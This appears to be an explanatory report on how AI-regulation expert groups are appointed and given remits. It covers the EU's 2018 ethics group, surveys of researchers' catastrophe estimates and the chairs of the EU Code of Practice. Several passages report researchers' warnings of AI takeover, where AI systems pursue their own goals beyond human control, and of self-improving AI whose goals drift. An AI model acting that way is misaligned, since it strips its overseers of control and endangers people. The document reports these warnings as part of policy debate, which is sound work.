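# How expert working groups on AI regulation are chosen, given their remits and judged

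## What expert groups do in AI rule-making and why their members disagree about risk

Expert working groups on AI regulation are panels of outside specialists, often university researchers, whom a government or an international body asks to help make the rules. The European Commission set up an early one in 2018 to advise on AI ethics and policy. Since then, independent experts have drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a group of academics has reported to the governor of California, and the EU and the United Nations have each created a scientific panel. The appointing body is the office or assembly that chooses the members and can accept, change or ignore what they produce. Its choice of members matters more than it would in a settled field, because AI researchers publicly disagree, sometimes by a factor of thousands, about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A panel's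 membership may therefore affect which dangers the rules address.

### From statute to technical text

To regulate AI in full detail, legislators would have to know which tests reveal a dangerous capability, how long those tests stay valid and what security protects a model from theft. Few legislators know this, and the answers change faster than they can pass laws. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's later term for models that can perform many different tasks and serve as the base of many products. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the legislators had to add rules for such models before they reached a deal in December 2023. Vague wording also has a political use, because parties that cannot agree on a number can often agree on the word "adequate" and leave the number to someone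 else.

The Act states many duties in general terms, and later texts spell out what they mean in practice. Companies whose models carry systemic risk (roughly, large-scale risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models) must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A code of practice is a voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they meet such duties; a company that declines to sign has to convince the regulator some other way. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Following it creates a presumption of legal compliance, which is worth more to a company than signing a code, but standards take years to write, and the code fills the gap in the meantime. The Commission also issues guidance, which does not bind the courts, to set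 out its own reading of the statute, for instance on who counts as the provider of a model that another firm has modified.

Texts further down this chain read more like engineering instructions, and elected politicians are likely to have had less involvement in them. Outside experts usually become involved at these lower levels.

### Writing, advising and assessing

Some groups do expert-led drafting, in which outside specialists, rather than officials or the regulated companies, write the text that becomes a rule or its basis. The chairs of the EU Code of Practice had this job. Other groups advise the people who write the rules. California's working group, for example, published a report of principles and left the bill to legislators. Still others only assess evidence. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, reviews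 research on the risks of general-purpose AI and by design recommends no policy.

Drafting, advising and assessing evidence give experts different kinds of influence. Drafters write the text that everyone else comments on, and anyone who objects needs to offer replacement wording. The body that appoints advisers can set their advice aside, although a politician who wants to act will find it useful. Evidence assessors have no control over the rule, but they help determine which dangers a legislator can credibly cite. For example, a drafter who thinks loss of control over AI is likely can try to make a test for it mandatory, while an assessor with the same belief can argue for a longer chapter on it.

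One group may hold two jobs. The EU's 2018 group wrote voluntary ethics guidelines and also advised the Commission on policy and investment.

### How an appointing body sets remit and composition

An expert group's remit sets out in writing what the group may examine, must produce and may not decide. The group's legal basis determines how secure it is. The AI Act requires the EU Scientific Panel, whereas a group set up at a governor's request lasts only as long as the governor stays interested. The call for candidates affects the work before anyone joins, because specialists tend not to apply if it leaves out their subject. The appointing body then specifies the group's questions and outputs in the terms of reference.

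An appointing body can influence a group just as much in less obvious ways. If it gives systemic risk its own subgroup, that topic is guaranteed drafters, pages and meeting time, while a topic without a subgroup has to be fitted into another subgroup's work. A short deadline favours text that members have already written. The right of final approval lets the appointing body remove what it dislikes, and members who expect this may leave a proposal out themselves, so that no record of it remains.

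A group's composition is the mix of its members' disciplines, employers, countries, funding and publicly stated views. Eligibility rules set minimum requirements, such as a doctorate or independence from AI companies. Quotas spread the seats over countries, regions or sexes. A conflict-of-interest rule that bans financial ties to AI companies keeps out people whose income may depend on weak regulation, but it also keeps out many of those who have trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Conflict-of-interest rules usually cover financial interests but not opinions. A researcher who owns company shares may fail a test that a researcher funded by a foundation dedicated to preventing AI catastrophe would pass.

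The chair sets the agenda and often keeps the master draft. One leader of California's group, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the state's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047.

These choices also affect whether outsiders accept the result. Political scientists distinguish three grounds for acceptance, which can be illustrated by a school changing its start time. Parents may accept the new time because they, the pupils and the teachers had a say in it (input legitimacy), because the head announced the meetings, published the minutes and answered objections (throughput legitimacy), or because the pupils now arrive awake and learn more (output legitimacy). A decision can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. For example, a head who consults nobody may still choose the best time. Expert groups depend heavily on output legitimacy because nobody elected their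 members, but it is the hardest of the three to show before a rule has been in force for some years.

### Public positions on catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known early statement on it, a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That year Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at twenty percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites his figure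 in support of a halt.

Three years later, a more specific appeal came from inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also argued that no company or country will slow down alone, because its competitors would not. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

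*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Signing the statement shows support for having a way to slow AI development, but it is poor evidence of how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. The statement gives no probability and does not mention extinction. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Laura Weidinger, another signatory, wrote about governance, safety and technology that serves the public interest.

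Individuals have been blunter. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and even a US president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He said many people would quite likely die during the transition or soon after it. He put the risk of takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin,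 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hinton warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Other prominent researchers think nearly the opposite. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of doom that run from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, with Hinton at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%. A gap in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the spread, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research. The estimates differ partly because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power, or something wider. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind,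 put extinction at about 50% without naming a period, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These two estimates can't be ranked because only the second specifies a period.

Researchers who think the emphasis on catastrophe is misplaced seldom claim that AI is harmless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made perhaps the strongest case. They object that estimates of the risk of catastrophe rest on neither past frequencies nor a tested theory, so a government that acts on 10% rather than 1% is acting on somebody's intuition. They also argue that AI is a "normal technology", as electricity was. Inventions may come quickly, but firms, hospitals and armies adopt them slowly, which leaves time to find and correct failures. On this view, rule-makers do better to strengthen ordinary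 defences than to plan for a sudden takeover. Security specialists in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reach a compatible conclusion, that the incidents already on record justify tighter oversight but not panic. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

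Ball's charge fits some company executives better than it fits Bengio, who works at a university. The objection about numbers is sound, but it applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.01%. The two camps disagree mainly about speed. Institutions can learn from accidents if adoption takes decades, but they may not have time if AI systems soon do most AI research, as the July signatories fear.

### What surveys of researchers show

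The newest expert estimates compare the risk from AI under slow and rapid progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. AI remains a capable assistant in the slow case and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

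| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They differed over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before so many people died. The published highlights give medians without the number of respondents or the spread of their answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts, from industry and academia among other fields, who make forecasts every month. (Narayanan is one of the paper's authors.)

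The best source with a large sample of published AI researchers and a known response rate is still a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those invited. One question was about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median, which indicates that a minority gave very high estimates.

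Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey's median risk estimate is too high. AI Impacts says it worked hard to limit this kind of bias, and its response rate is higher than the 4% it cites for a rival survey from University College London.

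The London team asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "our survey suggests not". The two results are compatible because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that are happening now.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how experts define catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that included policy advisers as well as AI researchers, counted any financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel treated $100 billion in damage, or 50 deaths, as a "major harm event", and its median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050. Two members of a drafting group could both call catastrophe "likely" or "remote" but mean events that differ in size by several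 orders of magnitude.

A person's estimate of the risk also doesn't determine what they want done about it. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a far more drastic step than a median risk of a few percent might suggest. Someone who accepts an estimate of a 5% chance of extinction may find that risk intolerable, while someone else may consider the estimate too uncertain to justify any rule.

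Estimates of AI risk depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is put. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer before the discussion was around 50%, ten times the figure from the 2023 survey. The audience was self-selected, as is, in part, any expert group that recruits through an open call.

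## The EU's 2018–2019 expert group and its dispute over long-term risks

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) had 52 members and worked from June 2018 to July 2020. The European Commission asked it for two main documents, a set of ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Members disagreed over two proposals for the guidelines: a passage on the dangers of AI far more capable than any that then existed, and a list of "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The objections to the two proposals came mostly from different members, and the final text of April 2019 contained a weakened version of each.

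### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission had planned a smaller group of up to 30 people, as set out in its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued in March 2018. Members would sit in their own name, represent an interest shared by several organisations, or represent a single organisation such as a company, university or trade union. The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, judged applicants on competence in fields ranging from engineering and law to philosophy, neuroscience and the arts. For individuals, it also sought a balance of gender, age and geography. None of the criteria concerned an applicant's opinion of AI risk. The conflict-of-interest test covered only people sitting in their own name.

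The European Commission picked 52 members from nearly 500 applications in what it called a "transparent and competitive selection process". According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, it refused a request for the members' conflict-of-interest declarations because they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check how it had assessed those conflicts.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, divided the membership into 23 seats for companies, 19 for academia and 10 for civil society in slides for a European Parliament event (Metzinger 2019). He counted only four philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta put industry at 26 seats, half the total, because they included the lobbying associations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told them that the software company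 SAP had in effect three voices: its own expert, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. She added that no academic specialist in data protection had a seat. Counts by employer miss some ties to industry. Access Now, a digital rights organisation on the civil-society side, took money from technology companies but still argued for red lines.

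At least one member, Jaan Tallinn, had a long public record on catastrophic risk. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, according to his biography on the latter's website. The Commission evidently did not screen out people with this background. The remit did not exclude their subject either, since the first task in the call was to advise on "mid to long-term challenges and opportunities". But the separate task of writing ethics guidelines had its own list of topics, which included fairness, safety, privacy and the future of work but not loss of control over AI, so anyone who wanted the guidelines to cover it had to persuade the other members.

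### The passage on longer-term concerns

The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. "Potential longer-term concerns" was the last of five "critical concerns", with a notice that the passage had been "highly controversial" and that members had not reached agreement. In a single paragraph, the draft acknowledged that all existing AI worked in narrow domains and that the long-term scenarios might be very improbable, but argued that the harm in some of them could be very high. It concluded that Europe should keep them in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty.

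The footnotes gave three examples. AI systems with subjective experience might suffer in large numbers, and people might have to give them rights. "Artificial moral agents", systems that make their own moral judgements and act on them, could make it hard to hold humans responsible. The third example was self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not confined to one domain. Such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could build another. Even if the designers had implemented human values carefully, nothing would guarantee that the original goals survived each step. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 feared something close to this.

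The passage recommended attention and research funding but placed no duty on any company, so the members were arguing about whether an official European text should mention these scenarios at all.

In the final text the group kept the heading and a few sentences recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns, but dropped the explanations of how each danger might arise. AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence appeared only in a footnote, which recorded that some members considered them examples of such concerns and many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", which overstates the change.

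Metzinger was the passage's most visible advocate. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician outside the group, helped him late in the process. In a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström writes that the final version did not include their joint text. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Their article relies on interviews with Metzinger and other members, but it does not quote Dignum or Floridi or give their reasons.

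If the account is right, the decisive objection came from academics who work on AI ethics, not from companies. Dignum and Floridi also had unusual leverage because the draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose main paper they had written with eleven others. Losing them would almost certainly have embarrassed the group.

The public consultation drew more than 500 comments and gave the passage's supporters less help than they might have hoped. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology-policy think tank, warned that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, focused its advice on malicious use and security, which were easier to defend in Brussels because the EU's plan for AI already mentioned them.

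### The red lines

The red lines had more support and faced different opposition. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been asked to define them. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

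*EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, compares a leaked early version of the guidelines with the December draft. The leaked version had a "Red Lines" section listing applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The December draft listed the same kinds of use as "critical concerns", so the main retreat came before the public saw an official text.

The positions themselves had also softened. On citizen scoring in limited areas such as schools, the December draft called for a transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out. On covert AI, it said people should know, or be able to find out, that they were dealing with a machine. But an earlier section of the same draft still held that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring.

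The words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the final version. Klöver and Fanta attribute this to the industry representatives, and Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as the leading opponent. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger concluded that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles, though he qualified this a little in his own slides by noting that there can be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off.

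### How the consensus rule favoured omission

Under the Commission's call, the group was to adopt its documents by consensus. If it voted instead, a simple majority would decide. Only after a vote could members attach their reasons to the document, and only if they had voted against it or abstained.

The need for consensus also makes a disputed sentence easier to cut than to keep, because it can stay only if every member who might otherwise walk out consents. Companies could use this against the red lines, and two academics could use it against the longer-term concerns. Time pressure probably helped both, because the consultation closed on 1 February and the group planned to finalise the text on 18 and 19 March. Metzinger took both of the options open to a minority that had lost the argument, accepting a footnote and going to the newspapers.

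Critics of the guidelines did not necessarily agree about long-term risk. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that the Commission had appointed as an institutional member, shared Metzinger's objection to the guiding idea of "trustworthy AI", as its response to the draft, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, shows. Its later position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but argues against putting AGI at the centre of policy. A 2025 paper cannot show what anyone argued in 2019, but it suggests that AlgorithmWatch and Metzinger differed on long-term risk.

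This case only partly supports those who propose larger and more varied groups to keep a few like-minded experts from writing their fears into law. A broad group that must agree can remove a minority's view of catastrophic risk as easily as a small group can promote one, whether or not the view is correct.

### Metzinger's criticism and the replies

Metzinger assessed the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as they came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces extracts in which he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says they ignore long-term risks. He also thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and a dishonest company with reliable AI would behave badly more effectively. Yet he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject and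 told Klöver and Fanta that nothing from China or the United States came close.

His broader charge was "ethics washing", by which he meant organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace binding law. Times Higher Education reported that he urged university leaders at a conference in Paris to take the debate away from industry, and accused technology firms of funding academic research to create an illusion of action.

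The Commission praised the process without addressing the details. Mariya Gabriel, then the commissioner for the digital economy, spoke of "a solid foundation based on EU values" after "extensive and constructive engagement" with business, academia and civil society, Silicon Republic reported. The group had partly anticipated the charge of ethics washing by stating in its December draft that the guidelines were neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group's work, took a similar position in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Her subtitle describes the guidelines as part of "a continuous journey" towards a governance framework.

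The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, which supports Smuha's reading over Metzinger's, at least on whether ethics would replace law. The charge of delay is harder to dismiss. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the ethics guidelines late, and they note that this suited Digitaleurope. After the Commission's White Paper on AI appeared in February 2020, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

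### What reached the AI Act

In its second document, the policy and investment recommendations of June 2019, the group restored one red line by calling for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had opposed each other over the guidelines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals. The AI Act of 2024 went further, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The law treated the five concerns in the December 2018 draft in very different ways.

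| Concern in the December 2018 draft | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Bans live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Covert AI systems | Requires providers to let people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| Citizen scoring | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harmful treatment |
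| Lethal autonomous weapons | Leaves systems used only for military purposes outside the law |
| Longer-term concerns | No counterpart in the 2021 proposal; later duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk |

The match does not prove that the group caused the bans, because the European Parliament and many campaigners also wanted them. The influence of the group's final guidelines is easier to trace. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists their seven requirements as human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The preamble to the AI Act cites the guidelines by name, and several of the requirements have close equivalents in the Act's binding duties for high-risk systems. The group's vocabulary has lasted less well. ALLAI (2024),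 the organisation of former member Catelijne Muller, complained that the first draft of the 2024–2025 Code of Practice no longer contained the word "trustworthy".

The longer-term concerns returned from outside the group. Tallinn's Future of Life Institute kept pressing them in Brussels, and in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, its EU team named existential risk from increasingly powerful AI as one of its two priorities. After ChatGPT, legislators added rules on systemic risk to the AI Act, and its preamble now mentions the difficulty of keeping a model aligned with human intent. This is recognisably the subject of the 2018 footnote on self-improving AI, although ChatGPT's success explains its return better than anything the group wrote. In March 2026, The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reported that EU regulators were getting expert help to watch for companies "losing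 control" of their own AI.

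## How the chairs of the EU Code of Practice were chosen and what they were asked to write

In 2024 DG CNECT's new AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed 13 outside experts to write the Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people could comment on the drafts, but they had no vote. DG CNECT had also picked the 2018 expert group, but that group worked by consensus, which gave any member who was prepared to walk out some power over the text.

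### What Article 56 leaves open

The Code's legal basis is Article 56 of the AI Act, which MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reprints in full. The AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice, which should cover at least the duties in Article 53, which bind every provider of a general-purpose model, and those in Article 55, which bind only providers of models with systemic risk. The article names four matters in particular: keeping technical documentation up to date, the level of detail in the public summary of training data, the types and sources of systemic risk, and how to assess and manage that risk. It set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and if there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself.

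The article contains very little on procedure. The AI Office "may invite" model providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia, independent experts and others "may support the process". No provision covers who writes the text, how the AI Office picks the writers, which interests disqualify them or whether participants vote. The word "chair" does not occur. Read literally, the article treats model providers as participants and independent experts as supporters. The AI Office had the experts write the code and held a series of meetings with the providers, an arrangement the wording permits but hardly implies.

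### From a closed plan to an open call

Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, writes in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), on Verfassungsblog, that the AI Office first planned to draft the Code "behind closed doors" and swung to "the opposite extreme" after criticism. He gives this only one sentence and names no critics, so his account is weak evidence of how much the pressure mattered.

*Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, an August 2024 opinion piece by Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer, traces the design to an earlier precedent, the EU's code on disinformation. Many who audited the first version of that code, in 2018, thought the companies had promised too little. The Commission then brought in civil society and pushed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss and had worked on the AI Act negotiations, and Kutterer,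 who headed a consultancy, say the AI Office used this experience as its blueprint. If they are right, the decision to have independent chairs was a response to weak self-regulation and had nothing to do with anyone's views on catastrophic risk.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open from 30 July to 25 August, during the summer holidays. It invited model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society, rightsholders and independent experts to join a "plenary" that would meet online. Companies had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society organisations had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group of stakeholders. Academics and other independent experts needed only relevant expertise and could live anywhere, so the AI Office could appoint chairs from outside Europe.

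### Criteria and appointments

The same form let academics and independent experts volunteer as chairs. The call required candidates to have expertise in the subject of at least one working group, the ability to run a large process and synthesise many people's comments, and no "financial interest or other interest" that could affect their impartiality. Candidates also had to declare any direct or indirect interests, and the AI Office reserved the right to publish these declarations. The AI Office did not ask what candidates thought about the risks of AI or explain whether a strongly held public position could count as an "other interest".

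Chairs were unpaid, though the call listed weekly commitments and intensive working periods from September to April. In practice, candidates needed a salary from elsewhere, and the independence rule made an AI company an unlikely source, which left universities, foundations and non-profits. These terms probably did as much to produce an academic panel as any preference in the AI Office.

On 24 September 2024, with the chairs still unannounced and the first plenary less than a week away, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were questioning how the Commission was choosing them. He added that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the selection. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had particularly championed codes of practice during the negotiations, had resigned on 16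 September. Earlier that year, the MEPs Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss had asked about the choice of the AI Office's director in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*. They thought the job should go to an international expert with a proven record.

The European Commission made the appointments on 30 September, the day of the opening plenary. Its *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the 13 and states that selection had "prioritised expertise, independence, and ensuring geographical diversity and gender balance". The call had not listed geography or gender as criteria for chairs, although both were to be expected in EU appointments. Five of the 13 were women. Ten came from EU countries, but eight had their main listed post at an institution in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom.

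### Four working groups, three of them on systemic risk

The AI Office had set the working groups' topics in July, before it knew who would apply. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright: the documents that providers must keep for regulators and for companies using their models, providers' copyright policies, and the public summary of training data. Working Group 2 covered how to identify and assess systemic risks, including model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Working Group 3 covered measures to reduce those risks, such as protecting a model and its data centres from attack. Working Group 4 covered risk management inside the companies and the reporting of serious incidents.

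Three groups worked mainly on duties that apply to the few companies with the most powerful models (the Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations), and one group handled everything that applies to all providers. The four matters listed in Article 56 are split more evenly, with two on systemic risk and two on documentation and training data.

The division settled several things before drafting began. Nine of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs would work on systemic risk, and copyright lawyers would share a group with specialists in technical documentation. The systemic-risk work was split into finding a risk, reducing it and then managing it internally. This is the standard cycle of corporate risk management, and it assumes that the company runs the process and the regulator checks it. The AI Office kept for itself the template for the training-data summary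 and a first proposal for the list of systemic risks, which Group 2 was to develop.

The division may simply reflect workload. Copyright law already existed in 2024, but there was hardly any agreed method for deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a duty to "assess and mitigate" such risks needed more writing than a duty to keep documents. The division also left the most contested question open. The call defined systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as well as threats to public safety, so a chair could have made discrimination a mandatory risk or left it out, and the drafts did both at different times. But no group had the task of defending fundamental rights, so supporters of those rights had to make their case to people appointed to write about something else.

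In the published Code the three systemic-risk groups' work became a single chapter, Safety and Security, which holds ten of the twelve commitments.

### The 13 chairs and vice-chairs

The Commission's short biographies give each person's field and post, and in some cases work on AI safety or on the most advanced models.

| Group | Name and role | Discipline | Main post listed | Safety or frontier-AI work in the biography |
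|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuria Oliver, co-chair (transparency) | Human-centric AI | ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Advisory panel of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert, co-chair (copyright) | Law | Goethe University Frankfurt | None mentioned |
| 1 | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair (transparency) | Societal impact of AI models | Stanford University | None mentioned |
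| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair (copyright) | Law | University of Ottawa | None mentioned |
| 2 | Matthias Samwald, chair | AI in medicine and science | Medical University of Vienna | Research on safe and reliable AI systems |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | AI governance | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Standards for frontier AI |
| 2 | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Systems design | Independent | Helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's research team |
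| 3 | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Machine learning | Université de Montréal and Mila | None mentioned, though he signed the 2023 extinction statement |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | AI policy | KIRA Center, Berlin | Lead writer of the International Scientific Report |
| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | AI research | University of Cambridge (doctoral candidate) | Co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute |
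| 4 | Marietje Schaake, chair | Technology policy, former MEP | Stanford University | None mentioned |
| 4 | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | AI governance | Center for a New American Security (adjunct fellow) | Responsible development of the most advanced AI |
| 4 | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Computer science | Stanford University (doctoral candidate) | Technical AI governance |

"None mentioned" describes only the contents of a person's biography, not their opinions. For example, the Commission introduced Bengio as a deep-learning pioneer but left out his signature on the extinction statement and his role as chair of the International Scientific Report (later the International AI Safety Report). The biographies do not show whether the other 12 signed that statement or similar letters.

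The appointments do show a pattern by subject. If Bengio counts, eight of the nine people on the systemic-risk groups had worked on AI safety, frontier models or their governance, compared with one of the four on transparency and copyright. The appointing body may have wanted to promote concern about catastrophe, or it may have looked for expertise in model evaluation, a field built by many people who were worried about what the models might do. Working on frontier models also does not make someone a pessimist. Ziosi, for example, had written her doctorate partly on algorithmic bias.

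The chairs of Working Group 3 had the closest ties to one another. Privitera was the lead writer of the report that Bengio chaired, and Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. These ties may have helped them write quickly. They also meant that the first sceptical response to a proposal on reducing risk came fairly late, through a comment form.

### Who wrote, who commented and who approved

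As Zenner and Kutterer had predicted, the chairs became "de facto pen holders". The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the first draft, dated 14 November 2024, with support from the AI Office and using some 430 responses to a public consultation. They published a second draft on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Their task under the call was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework", which left them free to reject any comment.

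The other participants commented on the drafts. According to MediaLaws, each working group had about 300 participants, who could answer online polls, send in written questions, fill in a questionnaire on each draft or apply for one of about ten speaking slots per meeting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes meetings in which participants could not unmute themselves and had no chat function. They voted for each other's questions on a website, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up later.

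Model providers had an additional channel. The call promised them dedicated workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, because they were the companies that would have to apply the Code. The AI Office was to give the minutes to all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said this never happened. Its report also says that civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft, when the organisers warned that only minor changes were still possible. (MediaLaws writes that civil society had no such workshop at all, but the campaigners quote someone who followed the process closely.)

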